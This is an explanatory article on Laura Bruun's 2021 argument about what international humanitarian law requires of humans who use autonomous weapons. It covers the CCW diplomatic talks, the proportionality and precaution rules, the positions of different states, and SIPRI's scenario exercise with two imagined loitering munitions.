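# Laura Bruun on what the law of war says, and does not say, about the human role in using autonomous weapons

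## The post's argument and the law behind it

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how parties to an armed conflict may fight. Most of it is in the Geneva Conventions of 1949, their Additional Protocols and customary law. An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once switched on by a person, can find, choose and attack targets with no further human input. In *Autonomous weapon systems*, a November 2021 post on the Humanitarian Law & Policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Laura Bruun argued that IHL is clear about which effects of force are unlawful but less clear about how armed forces may produce lawful ones. For example, shelling a whole village to destroy one parked lorry is illegal, whether a person or software aims the gun. The treaties are much less clear about whether a person must weigh the harm to the villagers against the value of destroying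 the lorry, or whether software may do so.

Bruun was then a research assistant at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control. She had come from Airwars, a British NGO. She assessed reports of civilian casualties from US and Russian airstrikes in Syria and Iraq there, according to Just Security's page *Laura Bruun*. She has since become a senior researcher at SIPRI.

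She wrote for diplomats, with an upcoming review conference in mind. States discuss AWS in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The treaty's members hold a review conference every five years, and SIPRI's calendar lists the sixth for 13–17 December 2021, about a month after the post appeared. Human Rights Watch (2021) described that conference as the widely accepted deadline for action. The group wanted states either to open negotiations there on a binding treaty or to take the matter to another forum.

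### A weapon that its surroundings set off

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021), the SIPRI study behind the post, is the source of the definition of AWS given above. States have never agreed on one. The study omits the word "lethal", which the diplomats' mandate uses, because lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon, not on its design, and because a weapon can do harm without killing anyone.

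A soldier with a rifle picks a person, a place and a moment, and then fires. With an autonomous weapon, someone first loads a target profile, the set of features, such as shape or heat, that the weapon's sensors use to identify targets. Once someone activates the weapon, it strikes when something in its surroundings matches the profile, so the environment triggers the force as much as any person's input does. The human decision can therefore come much earlier than with older weapons, and it rests on assumptions about what the area will look like at the time of the strike.

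This helps militaries because the weapon can work where the enemy has cut the radio links and can react faster than a person could. But the people who configure and launch it will not necessarily know exactly what it will hit, or where, when, or in what circumstances.

### The rules it has to meet

Most of the legal debate concerns four rules in the treaty that the ICRC publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*.

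- Distinction (Article 48). The parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against military objectives. A gunner may fire on an enemy tank but not on the bakery across the street.
- Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)). An attack is unlawful if the civilian harm that its planners should expect would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A sniper on the roof of a full apartment block is a lawful target. A bomb that brings the block down on its residents is not a lawful way to reach him.
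- Precautions in attack (Article 57). Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and hold back if the harm would be excessive. They must also break off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A pilot on the way to bomb an arms depot who sees schoolchildren filing out of the building has to stop.
- Weapons review (Article 36). A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Take a state that wants to buy a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area, searches for a target and strikes it. Its lawyers need to know, before the purchase, whether the sensor can tell an armoured vehicle from a farm tractor.

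Lawyers generally treat distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds every party to a conflict. Opinion is divided on whether the duty to review weapons also binds states outside the Protocol. Most states regard reviews as good practice, though, and the United States set up its own review system in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues knew of relatively few states that conducted reviews regularly.

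The Protocol's wording helps illustrate Bruun's point. It describes the forbidden outcomes clearly but often leaves open who must avoid them. Article 48 addresses "the Parties to the conflict". Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to mean people, but its duty to call off an attack doesn't specify who must act. The attack must stop if "it becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one, without any mention of whom it must be apparent to. When a bomber crew was overhead, this was clearly the crew. Once an autonomous weapon has flown out of radio range, only its software could detect the error.

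### What the diplomats had agreed by 2021

States began discussing AWS under the CCW in 2014, after a coalition of NGOs called for a new protocol to ban them. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks. Every CCW member may take part and the group decides by consensus, so a single delegation can keep a phrase out of a text.

The GGE agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce the whole list in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. Bruun builds on three points in it: IHL applies fully to AWS, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and "human–machine interaction" should ensure that their use is lawful. Diplomats use that last term to cover human control, judgement and supervision across a weapon's development and use. They needed a broad term because most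 states spoke of "human control", but the United States preferred "human judgement" and insisted that the GGE remove "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report.

The principle on human–machine interaction, added in 2019, is nearly circular. It ties the human role to legal compliance. Under it, states should consider the operational context and the weapon's characteristics when deciding how much interaction they need, but it does not specify how much interaction compliance requires. Article 36 (2019), an NGO that shares its name with the weapons-review rule, called the principle useful only as a placeholder for more substantial work elsewhere. The group pointed out that "operational context" could refer to one specific operation or to something as broad as use at sea.

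States had also not agreed on whether existing law was enough. According to the chair's summary of the 2019 talks, published by UNODA (2019), the UN's disarmament office, some delegations thought current IHL could deal with any challenge from AWS, while others saw uncertainties in it. The pandemic then disrupted the talks for more than a year. In 2021 the GGE met for 20 days, more than in any earlier year, but Bruun reports no further consensus on what humans must do when forces use an AWS in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, her account of that year for SIPRI's Yearbook.

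### From disagreement to four questions

The post starts from two points that everyone in the GGE accepted, that some human involvement is necessary and that no single level of it suits every weapon and setting. Bruun argues that existing IHL does not specify how, or on what basis, a state should work out the right level for a given case, and that states fill this gap in opposite ways. Some hold that machines may take over any task as long as the effects are lawful, while others hold that the law implicitly requires human agency throughout.

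She infers from this a risk that states will reach radically different conclusions about the same situation. Suppose two armies own the same loitering munition and face the same town. One lets the weapon search for targets unwatched for six hours, while the other requires an operator to approve every strike. Both report full compliance with IHL, and existing procedures offer little to reconcile them. Weapons reviews will not resolve the difference, because each state conducts its own. According to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, Austria noted in the 2019 talks that such reviews do not help to develop international standards.

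Disagreement alone is not a strong reason to clarify the law. States and experts have always argued over the rules on the conduct of war, including what counts as a "feasible" precaution, and armies have had to apply the rules anyway. Bruun's reason for treating this dispute differently is that autonomy brought the lack of clarity to the surface. While only people could pick out a target, nobody had to decide whether the law required people to do it. She wavers a little on her conclusion, though. Near the top of the post she writes that states "should" seek clarification, but by the middle she writes only that it "may" be warranted.

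Bruun proposes that states ask who should do what, when and where. She thinks these questions arise because autonomy brings more people into decisions in war and puts more time and distance between those people and the strike.

The "who" question is which people, and how many, may be responsible for complying with the law. That could be the commander who launches the weapon, or a group that includes whoever set the target profile. The "what" question is which of the tasks IHL imposes a machine may perform. The "when" question is how far ahead of a strike someone may make the judgements the law requires, and the "where" question is which places those duties apply to.

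Bruun expects limits to appear mainly when states combine the questions. Her own example is how the surroundings affect how long before an attack a proportionality assessment may be made, and who has to take part in it. An assessment made at noon may still be valid at dusk for an empty stretch of sea, but may be out of date within ten minutes for a market street.

Bruun suggests using scenarios to find such limits. Delegates would imagine an attack and vary its conditions, such as the hours since launch, the size of the area, or the number of tasks given to software, until they could see which tasks to keep with humans. SIPRI later ran an exercise of this kind. Bruun is confident that this approach would help states draw the lines. That may be optimistic, because two delegations may still disagree after a good scenario shows them exactly where they differ.

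Such lines were of practical use to the GGE because some delegations wanted to prohibit certain AWS outright and limit the rest. In a 2021 paper inspired by a French–German proposal, the chair suggested banning "fully" autonomous systems and regulating "partially" autonomous ones. Several delegations doubted that anyone could regulate by level of autonomy. Bruun's questions offer a different test, based on what the people around the weapon can and must still do.

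For most of the post, Bruun asks what the law already requires. In the last lines, she calls on states to consider what it *should* require of humans in the use of force, "regardless of the technology being used", because artificial intelligence raises the same problem in other parts of warfare. A new treaty would bind only the states that join it, whereas an interpretation of existing IHL applies to everyone the rule already binds. But asking what the law should require also leaves some room for agreement, since a government can deny that current law requires human judgement and still accept that future law should. According to UNODA, the Review Conference in December decided that the GGE would continue its work, still by consensus.

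### The study behind the post

Bruun's claim about the law rests on the 2021 study, which she wrote with co-authors. SIPRI began the one-year project in early 2020. Bruun and her co-authors combined desk research with a series of online expert discussions in June 2020, and they thank 33 participants by name. The discussions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries paid for the work, and SIPRI presented the results to GGE delegates on 29 June 2021.

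Boulanin and colleagues call the study a mapping exercise and say it is not legal advice. For each rule, they set out how states and experts read it and where those readings differ. This is good evidence that states disagree, but weaker evidence that the law itself is unclear, because one camp might be wrong and mapping the readings does not show which.

The authors went further on one point, which Bruun left out of the post. They argue that lawful use of an AWS presupposes that people can foresee the weapon's effects, administer its operation, and trace what happened back to someone.

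The authors use "foresee" to mean reliably predict whether the weapon's effects would breach a prohibition. Prediction can fail because of the weapon's design, as with a system that keeps learning after its release, or because of poor testing. It can also fail when the user sends a well-tested weapon into a place that is too unpredictable. The authors think using an AWS whose effects nobody can sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful.

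Administering the weapon means running it so that its effects comply with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. Users can limit the weapon's settings, build in points of human contact during the operation, or control the environment to some degree. If they cannot limit the effects as IHL requires, the use is unlawful.

After an autonomous weapon is used, investigators must be able to trace its operation and effects to particular people, because the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, applies only to natural persons, and because a state is responsible for its agents' conduct. Without that link, they cannot establish whether anyone broke the law. According to the study, tracing had not featured prominently in the GGE.

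The post leaves out these conditions, so the law seems to require less there than it does in the study. A government that cares only about effects still has to foresee and limit them, so some weapons fail on either view of IHL. But Boulanin and colleagues say only that an AWS "arguably" must satisfy the conditions, which are their own distillation of the rules, not treaty text. The conditions also specify what has to be possible, but not how much of it a person must do. A commander might foresee a weapon's effects by studying the town herself, or by trusting a test report and a software forecast. Boulanin and colleagues leave it to states to decide whether relying on the report and forecast is good enough.

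## Who must decide, and what may be left to the machine

A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to take a position on Bruun's "who" and "what" questions, whether or not her government has one. Suppose an enemy radar is next to a clinic. Before a strike, a person or a program has to recognise the radar, estimate how many patients the blast would hurt, and judge whether that harm is excessive. If the commander leaves all this to software, she is assuming that the law allows it.

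Boulanin and colleagues found three positions on this among states and experts in 2021. On the effects-based reading, IHL exists to prevent unlawful harm, and it matters little whether a person or a machine prevents it. Software may handle the whole job at the clinic if it does it well enough. On the human-agency reading, the rules require certain results but also require people to make certain judgements. The commander must weigh the harm to the patients herself, however good the software is. On a middle reading, only humans bear the legal duties, but they may rely on machines, and perhaps ought to where this would reduce harm. The commander still decides, but if the software predicts casualties better than her staff can, she should probably use its prediction.

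The first two readings would lead to different conclusions if the technology were perfect. Supporters of the effects-based reading want people involved because current technology falls short, so they could accept less human involvement as it improves. Supporters of the human-agency reading believe people must make the judgments however good the technology becomes.

### Where the states stand

Boulanin and colleagues cite papers by the United States, Russia and Israel for the effects-based reading. For the human-agency reading, they cite Switzerland and a paper that Venezuela submitted for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. They place Germany, Australia and the United Kingdom between the two readings.

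The American placement looks doubtful, because the government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) treats a machine's finding as evidence for a person to weigh, which is close to the middle position. Whether she may rely on the finding depends, according to the paper, on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, how urgent the decision is, and whether she gives the finding appropriate weight beside other information, such as intelligence reports. The paper does argue, however, that IHL generally allows tools that aid decisions, and that a commander may use a weapon that picks targets she had not expressly intended to strike when she switched it on.

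More recent American statements suggest the same. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, reports that in March 2026 the US delegation again refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation also argues that IHL already requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions. A government that cared only about effects would have little reason to argue this, except perhaps to prevent a stricter text.

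Russia fits its label better. Boulanin and colleagues quote a 2020 Russian paper that credits autonomous weapons with removing risks caused by their operators, including the operators' "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". Those attitudes may also lead a soldier to hold fire. *Conventional weapons*, a page by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), describes Switzerland's submissions to the GGE as covering both legal compliance and the need to ensure human control. This is consistent with the human-agency reading but doesn't prove that Switzerland holds it.

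The groups are loose. Germany, for example, has its own paper but also signed a joint one with Austria, Brazil and six other states. Boulanin and colleagues cite the joint paper for the view that machines cannot make the judgements the rules require.

### Four reasons for a limit

In November 2022 SIPRI brought 27 legal experts from states, international organisations and universities to Stockholm for a two-day workshop. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, used the workshop to map where opinions had converged. They concluded that IHL lets people rely on machines, within limits, to inform, support and carry out parts of the judgements it requires. All the participants agreed that AWS may add to human decisions on the use of force but not replace them, so it seems that none of them defended the effects-based reading in its purest form. But they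 were a select group. The British foreign ministry paid for the project, the discussion was in English, and some smaller governments could not spare a lawyer.

Participants gave four reasons to limit reliance on machines: some rules explicitly address humans; machines cannot be held accountable; some rules call for judgements of context that nobody can reduce to technical indicators; and unlimited reliance would breach the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience.

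They most often cited Article 57, which puts its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's position paper of October 2025 relies on the same words. The ICRC argued that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law works only through what people decide and do. People must therefore determine whether their attacks are lawful, although machines may do some technical tasks.

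The best reply is that a rule can name who owes a duty without specifying how she must perform it. A taxpayer owes the authorities a correct return and may let software fill it in. Germany argued similarly that the rule on precautions does not "necessarily" require human intervention and that a weapon may lawfully switch itself off. Article 57 also does not bind the United States, which is not a party to the Protocol, and the customary rule on precautions, as the ICRC has formulated it, is in the passive voice and names nobody. Article 57 is good evidence that a person must answer for the precautions, but it takes a further argument to show that she must make the necessary judgments herself.

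The proportionality rule is difficult to leave to a machine because it requires a judgment about whether civilian deaths and injuries would be "excessive" compared with the military gain. The two have no common unit, and the value of the gain depends on how the battle stands at that moment. Other rules raise similar problems. Attackers must presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt, and must spare a fighter who is trying to surrender.

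Supporters of automation answer that people can make the value judgement beforehand and leave the software to apply it. Engineers would program in a target profile and the conditions under which the weapon may fire. But several workshop participants pointed out that users would then have to put numbers on the things they value, such as how many patients one radar is worth. Most or all participants thought that engineers might be able to encode "doubt", but only as a fail-safe in addition to a human evaluation.

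Armed forces may already use such numbers. Mako and Al-Thani describe reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of people to strike in Gaza. The limits in force reportedly allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking Hamas target, and operators often took about twenty seconds to approve each name. Lavender isn't an autonomous weapon, because it recommends targets and does not attack them, but the case is still a problem for both readings. A limit fixed in advance doesn't account for who is in a particular house, and an operator probably can't assess that in twenty seconds. Supporters of the human-agency reading have to explain what a judgement involves beyond a person's approval.

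Even so, the argument from "excessive" is the strongest of the four, at least where civilians are nearby.

The Martens Clause is weaker support. It dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899, and its 1977 version provides that, in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has argued that humanity requires compassion, which machines lack, and that the unease of many governments, experts and members of the public shows what public conscience dictates.

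Critics reply that a weapon without emotions may aim more carefully, that opinion is not unanimous, and that nobody can say whose conscience counts. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a source of law or only moral guidance. It also applies only where treaties don't cover an issue, and the United States (2019) called existing law a "comprehensive framework" for autonomy in weapons, which would leave no gap for the clause to fill. The ICRC left the clause out of its 2025 paper and still concluded that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, so the human-agency reading doesn't need the clause.

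### Two arguments for the machine

The Martens Clause is more useful against the claim that IHL permits whatever it does not prohibit. Britain has argued roughly this, saying that military necessity allows autonomous functions that serve a legitimate military purpose unless some other rule forbids them. Switzerland answers that an act can be unlawful without an explicit ban if it runs counter to the principles in the clause.

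The treaties' silence on whether machines may judge proportionality gives neither side a strong argument. The drafters of 1977 had little reason to ban it, so the lack of a ban is poor evidence that they would have allowed it. But their assumption that people would make the judgement is not a rule either. A ban would have to come from the words they wrote, such as "excessive" and "those who plan or decide".

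The other argument, which the United States made in 2019, is that autonomy could reduce the risk of civilian casualties. That would matter a great deal, because sparing civilians is the purpose of these rules, but it has to be shown for each weapon and each setting. The ICRC cautions that a weapon is less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy will try to hack it or deceive its sensors.

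The middle position already allows commanders to use machines where they really do less harm. Its weak point is the word "ought", because if a commander ought to follow the software whenever it does better than she would, her judgement may soon be limited to checking the software's record.

### Responsibility without judgement

The point about accountability has the widest support, since the GGE had already adopted it as a guiding principle in 2019. The principle requires states to retain "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems", because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. Boulanin and colleagues cite it as Guiding Principle (d), but in the list that the United States reproduces it is (b), and (d) calls for accountability through, among other things, a responsible chain of human command.

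This settles who must answer for an attack, but not who must make the judgements behind it. The commander near the clinic could satisfy the principle by accepting responsibility for whatever the weapon does in the next six hours, even if software made every judgement about proportionality. Boulanin and colleagues likewise note that the principle concerns human responsibility and not human agency.

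Many workshop participants argued that if an attack does not reflect anyone's agency, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for it. This is persuasive for criminal law, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind, but less persuasive for states. The American paper accepts that a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including with AWS.

In the same paper, Bruun and colleagues hold that accidental harm from a malfunction is not in itself a violation if nobody intended or foresaw the failure and the attacker had taken enough care. They report that states and experts seem to agree on this but have not settled how much care is enough. So a state's responsibility for a weapon's error may depend on what its people did beforehand and what the law required them to do.

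States also disagree about whether several people may share the responsibility. On one view it belongs to a single person, usually the commander who authorises the launch, because she is best placed to judge the circumstances. On another, everyone in the chain of command who contributes to the targeting may share it. Boulanin and colleagues cite Switzerland and Spain for the first view, Israel and Venezuela for the second, and Germany for both. Venezuela insists on human judgement but does not require one person to do all of it.

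Critics of sharing decisions fear that spreading responsibility will leave nobody fully responsible. Defenders reply that modern armies already decide this way, and they see no problem as long as it is clear who decides what and the study's three conditions hold. The United States gives the example of a commander who decides whether a precaution is feasible while a separate unit warns civilians.

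Bruun and colleagues found that by 2023 participants largely agreed that several people may share the duty to take precautions, which also fits the plural "those" in Article 57. Participants generally accepted that the duty does not, on its face, apply to the engineers who design the weapon. Some added that states must still choose designs that let the user cancel an attack.

When several people share the decisions behind an attack, one can go unmade even under a clear chain of command. An engineer defines what a radar looks like, a planner draws the search area, and an operator launches the weapon. Each has done their job properly, but none has asked whether the harm to this clinic would be excessive. *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, a European Society of International Law post on the GGE's April 2018 meeting, argues that each person must meet a standard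 of control in their own role, rather than contribute a little to a shared total. It reasons that if the law requires the operator to make all the targeting decisions, engineers must not build a weapon that can make them. The post assumes that humans must judge in real time, which supporters of the other readings dispute, but a separate standard for each role is useful even without that assumption.

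### What may stand for a target

Much of the judging happens when someone writes the target profile. A sensor can't detect whether a person is a combatant, so someone has to decide which measurable features may stand for that legal category.

Boulanin and colleagues report that some states treat any person or object inside a defined area of heavy fighting, sometimes called a "kill box", as presumptively a lawful target. Some also think that height, age, gait or assigned gender may help distinguish combatants from civilians. Other states and many NGOs doubt that this is lawful or even feasible. IHL does not explicitly prohibit using such indicators, but Boulanin and colleagues think relying on them alone is arguably not enough.

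People are the hardest targets to describe in this way because their legal status can change in seconds. Brehm (2019) points out in *Targeting people* that attackers must spare anyone who is defenceless because of wounds or sickness, or who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. A soldier who drops his rifle still has the same height, gait and uniform. For this reason, some states and the ICRC want to rule out AWS that target people. Others object that this reasoning depends on the limits of current sensors, and that machines may one day recognise surrender as well as people do.

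Some objects are easier to identify. A tank is a military objective by its nature and remains one. A school is a military objective only while an army uses it, for example as a headquarters, and it may look the same the day after the army leaves. Most workshop participants thought that AWS could more reliably identify objects that are military objectives by nature.

According to the ICRC's 2025 paper, armed forces generally use AWS against targets such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that milder forms of human control may be enough for some defensive systems of this kind. They are much more critical of a Dutch approach that leaves a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially where civilians are present. The ICRC (2026) warned in March of a trend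 towards looser limits on where forces may use these weapons and against which targets.

Even a weapon that recognises tanks perfectly raises a legal problem. IHL requires attackers to direct each attack at a "specific military objective". Lawyers have traditionally taken this to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. With an AWS, the attacker may know only that it will strike tanks of a certain type within a certain area.

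Some experts at the workshop thought that a specific objective could be a whole class of targets. The phrase "specific target or target group" also appears in the American paper of 2020. Others pointed to Article 51(5)(a) of the Protocol, which forbids attackers from treating several clearly separate objectives in a town as a single one. That rule does not quite fit, because it concerns bombardment, where shells also fall on the houses between the targets. A weapon that hits tanks one by one may spare those houses.

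The narrow reading still matters because if "all enemy tanks in the district" counts as one objective, a commander might assess the attack once and never consider the tank parked outside the clinic. Allowing a class of targets to count as one objective therefore seems reasonable only if the commander can foresee what is likely to be near each one.

The participants agreed on the extreme cases, saying that a whole mission is too broad to be a specific objective and that a weapon that "targets everything that moves" is unlawful. They disagreed about whether the user must know when and where the weapon will strike, or only what it will strike. They also disagreed about weapons that keep learning after launch. A handful considered these weapons unlawful however a force uses them, while a few thought that learning could make a well-tested weapon more reliable. The law sets no numerical threshold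 for how accurately a weapon must recognize targets.

### Unclear law or misread law

Most of these disputes involve an older dispute about where the limits on machines come from. Some workshop participants thought the present limits were technical and would recede. Others thought the limits came from legal principle, so better sensors could not remove them. Bruun and colleagues ask states to specify which kind of limit they mean. They also report that some see the vagueness of the rules as useful flexibility, while others want the rules clarified or new ones added.

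Governments that want to use autonomous weapons have an interest in reading the rules permissively, while those without them lose little by reading the rules strictly. Their disagreement still matters because states make international law, and their agreed practice helps to settle what a treaty means. Where states remain divided, there is no agreed practice to help interpret the treaty.

On some points, the law's wording and the states' own agreements are enough to show that one side is mistaken. The GGE's 2019 report, for example, places duties under IHL on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, not machines, so anyone who still holds that a machine can bear those duties has misread the law.

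The claim that people must make proportionality judgements is also stronger now than when Bruun wrote. The ICRC argued in 2025 that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and by 2026 the United States held that existing law already requires human judgement in applying the proportionality rule. The two still disagree about whether new rules are necessary, but neither now defends the view that only effects matter.

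The law seems unclear about how much of the work a person may hand over to a machine before the judgement is no longer their own. The treaties do not set out how specific a "specific military objective" has to be, and Bruun and colleagues found that the standard commentaries do not either. Even the United States, which thinks existing law is sufficient, has urged states to spell out how the rules apply to these weapons, which suggests that the answers are not already plain.

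## When and where the legal judgement must hold, tested on two imagined weapons

Suppose the commander near the clinic weighs the harm to the patients herself. She does so at one moment, using what she knows about one place, but the weapon may strike an hour later and several kilometres away. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, argues that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle, and that the open issue is where. Bruun's "when" and "where" questions are about the time and distance between the assessment and the strike.

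### When an attack begins

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions restrict "attacks", so it matters when an attack starts. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in ...", without specifying when an attack starts or ends. An attack with an autonomous weapon could start when engineers program the target profile, when someone switches the weapon on, when it begins searching for targets, or when it selects one.

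Suppose someone launches a weapon at noon and it selects a lorry as its target at two o'clock. If the attack begins at noon, the commander has to judge then everything the weapon might hit before it stops. If the attack begins at two, the legal requirements apply when there may be no person involved.

In their 2021 study, Boulanin and colleagues suggest two ways to find the starting point. The first is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger, but the answer can be unclear. A landmine might endanger people from the day a soldier lays it, or only once somebody approaches it. The second is to look for the act that sets off the attack, as the law on landmines seems to do.

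*Amended Protocol II* (1996), the CCW's rules on mines and booby-traps, prohibits their indiscriminate use. It defines this as "any placement" that is not directed against a military objective, or that may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. The soldier therefore has to get the judgement right when he lays the mine, even if it explodes months later. Activation is probably the closest equivalent for an AWS. Boulanin and colleagues allow a possible exception for a weapon that someone switches on far away and that starts searching only when it arrives.

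In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint SIPRI and ICRC report, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues also date the attack from activation. They argue that from then on, anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger, even if the sensors have not found it yet. The United States has been more doubtful, arguing in 2019 that the "mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all".

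The comparison with mines is helpful but not conclusive. The mine rules refer to "use" where Additional Protocol I refers to "attacks". Boulanin and colleagues think this could mean the drafters equated the two, but the drafters may also have changed the word because they doubted that laying a mine was an attack. Activation still seems the best point to treat as the start of an attack, because it is the last moment at which a person is certain to be involved. If the attack started later, the commander would still have some duties at launch, since the rule on precautions also binds those who plan an attack, but there would be a greater risk that nobody makes the final judgement.

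The end of an attack matters too, because a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended one may not. If an operator changes a weapon's target profile from tanks to lorries in mid-flight, it is hard to tell whether she has started a new attack or resumed the old one. It seems safer to treat the change as a new attack, since it endangers different people.

### How long a judgement lasts

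Few states had detailed positions on this in 2021. Most seemed to think that the faster the surroundings change, and the more likely civilians are to be there, the closer to the strike the assessment has to be. The chair of the 2020 talks summed this up by writing that human judgement had to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack. That standard rules out very old assessments but doesn't give commanders a specific time limit.

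The "where" question is more about which places the commander has to know about than where she sits. These could include the route the weapon flies, the area it searches, and the surroundings from which people might enter that area. Boulanin and colleagues found that states had not made clear how far an AWS may travel as part of an attack.

The mine rules are a precedent for limiting time and place together, because they let a mine stay active longer where someone controls the ground around it. Under *Amended Protocol II*, forces may generally use anti-personnel mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves only in a marked area monitored by soldiers and protected by a fence or similar barrier. Some mines that throw fragments in one direction may go without the fence for up to 72 hours, but only if they are right beside the unit that laid them and soldiers keep civilians out.

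### Whether someone must keep watching

Venezuela's paper for the Non-Aligned Movement and the joint paper by Austria, Brazil and others infer from the duty to call off an unlawful attack that someone must supervise an AWS and be able to intervene. Brehm similarly calls for "active and constant control over every individual attack". The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues reaches a slightly weaker conclusion, that supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

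Opponents reply that the law requires only feasible precautions, those practicable in the circumstances. They add that a duty of live supervision could outlaw "fire-and-forget" missiles, which armed forces already use and cannot recall after launch. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when a ship has to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react.

The missile objection works against a rule that every weapon must be recallable, but it is a weaker defence of long searches without supervision. A fire-and-forget missile usually flies for minutes at most towards a target that a person has already chosen, so little can change on the way. The law could accept a short delay between a person's decision and the strike and still reject a two-hour search for targets that nobody has chosen.

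The argument from feasibility has a problem too, because a commander who chooses a weapon without a radio link has herself made it impossible to cancel the attack. IHL also requires commanders to take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, so she should have to explain why she didn't use one she could call back.

But supervision may be of little use if the supervisor is tired or trusts the machine too readily. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke under which running unmanned vehicles safely takes one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. By that formula, one loitering munition with one payload needs three people, and ten such munitions need 21. An army that wants AWS to save personnel is unlikely to accept that requirement.

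### Three kinds of control

The 2020 report followed a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. It treats supervision as one of three ways to make an autonomous weapon more predictable or to make up for its unpredictability.

- Control over the weapon. Users can restrict the types of target, the search area, the search time and the size of the warhead. They can also have the weapon deactivate itself if it leaves its area or malfunctions.
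- Control over the environment. Users can send the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with fences, warnings or an exclusion zone at sea.
- Control through human–machine interaction. Users can watch the weapon work, veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that users have to combine these, and that when one kind is weak the others must be stricter. If an enemy jams the radio link, for example, the commander can no longer veto a strike, so she may have to choose a narrower target profile and an emptier area. For weapons that target people, they think human supervision or direct control is likely to be necessary in all circumstances. Weapons that target objects might not need it in some narrow cases.

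According to the report, experts agreed that users today should exercise at least these three kinds of control, though they disagreed about whether the limits on machines are technical or legal.

### Alpha-100 and Beta-100

On 22–23 January 2024, SIPRI held an exercise in Stockholm to try out the method that Bruun had proposed in 2021. Bruun (2024) describes the exercise in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The 22 experts she thanks by name included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, as well as people from universities, civil society and the ICRC.

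The experts discussed two imaginary loitering munitions, Alpha-100, which attacks tanks, and Beta-100, which attacks people. Both are meant mainly for places where radio links fail, so nobody could call them off. Each scenario had two parts, to match a proposal to prohibit some AWS and restrict the rest. In the first, the experts reviewed the weapon's design and intended use. They marked on a form whether it was permissible, permissible with limits or off-limits, and whether their reasons were legal, ethical, operational or political. In the second, they received a mission and chose the controls they would require from a list grouped under the three kinds above.

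SIPRI also gave each weapon two variations. The table follows the specifications in the report's annex. "Machine learning" means the software works out from examples how to recognise a target, instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

| Version | Targets | Method of recognition | Accuracy in good conditions | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Tanks and other armoured vehicles | Fixed rules on shape, heat and height | 85% | Empty combat zone |
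| Alpha, variation 1 | The same | Machine learning | 95% | Countryside between two villages |
| Alpha, variation 2 | Also pick-up trucks with a mounted turret | Machine learning | 88% | Highway that civilians normally use |
| Beta-100 | Armed people in uniform | Machine learning | 85% | Mountain trenches |
| Beta, variation 1 | Listed senior members of the enemy forces | Facial recognition | 85% | Cities |
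| Beta, variation 2 | Civilians taking part in hostilities | Detection of weapons, posture and emotion | 85% | Places unsafe for other forces |

Alpha-100 can search 20 km² for up to two hours. Beta-100 can search 15 km² for up to 20 minutes, although the report's overview figure gives 20 km². Alpha-100 cannot recognise people.

A rough calculation, not from Bruun's report, shows how much can change in two hours. An area of 20 km² is a square with sides of about 4.5 km. A person walking at 5 km/h covers 10 km in two hours, more than twice the width of the square. A family 5 km outside the square at launch could reach the middle in about an hour and a half, and Alpha-100 wouldn't recognise them. For her judgement to hold for the whole search, the commander has to know about people well beyond the search area. The experts similarly concluded that users need reliable knowledge of how civilians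 move in the wider area. Someone walking at the same speed would cover only about 1.7 km in Beta-100's 20 minutes.

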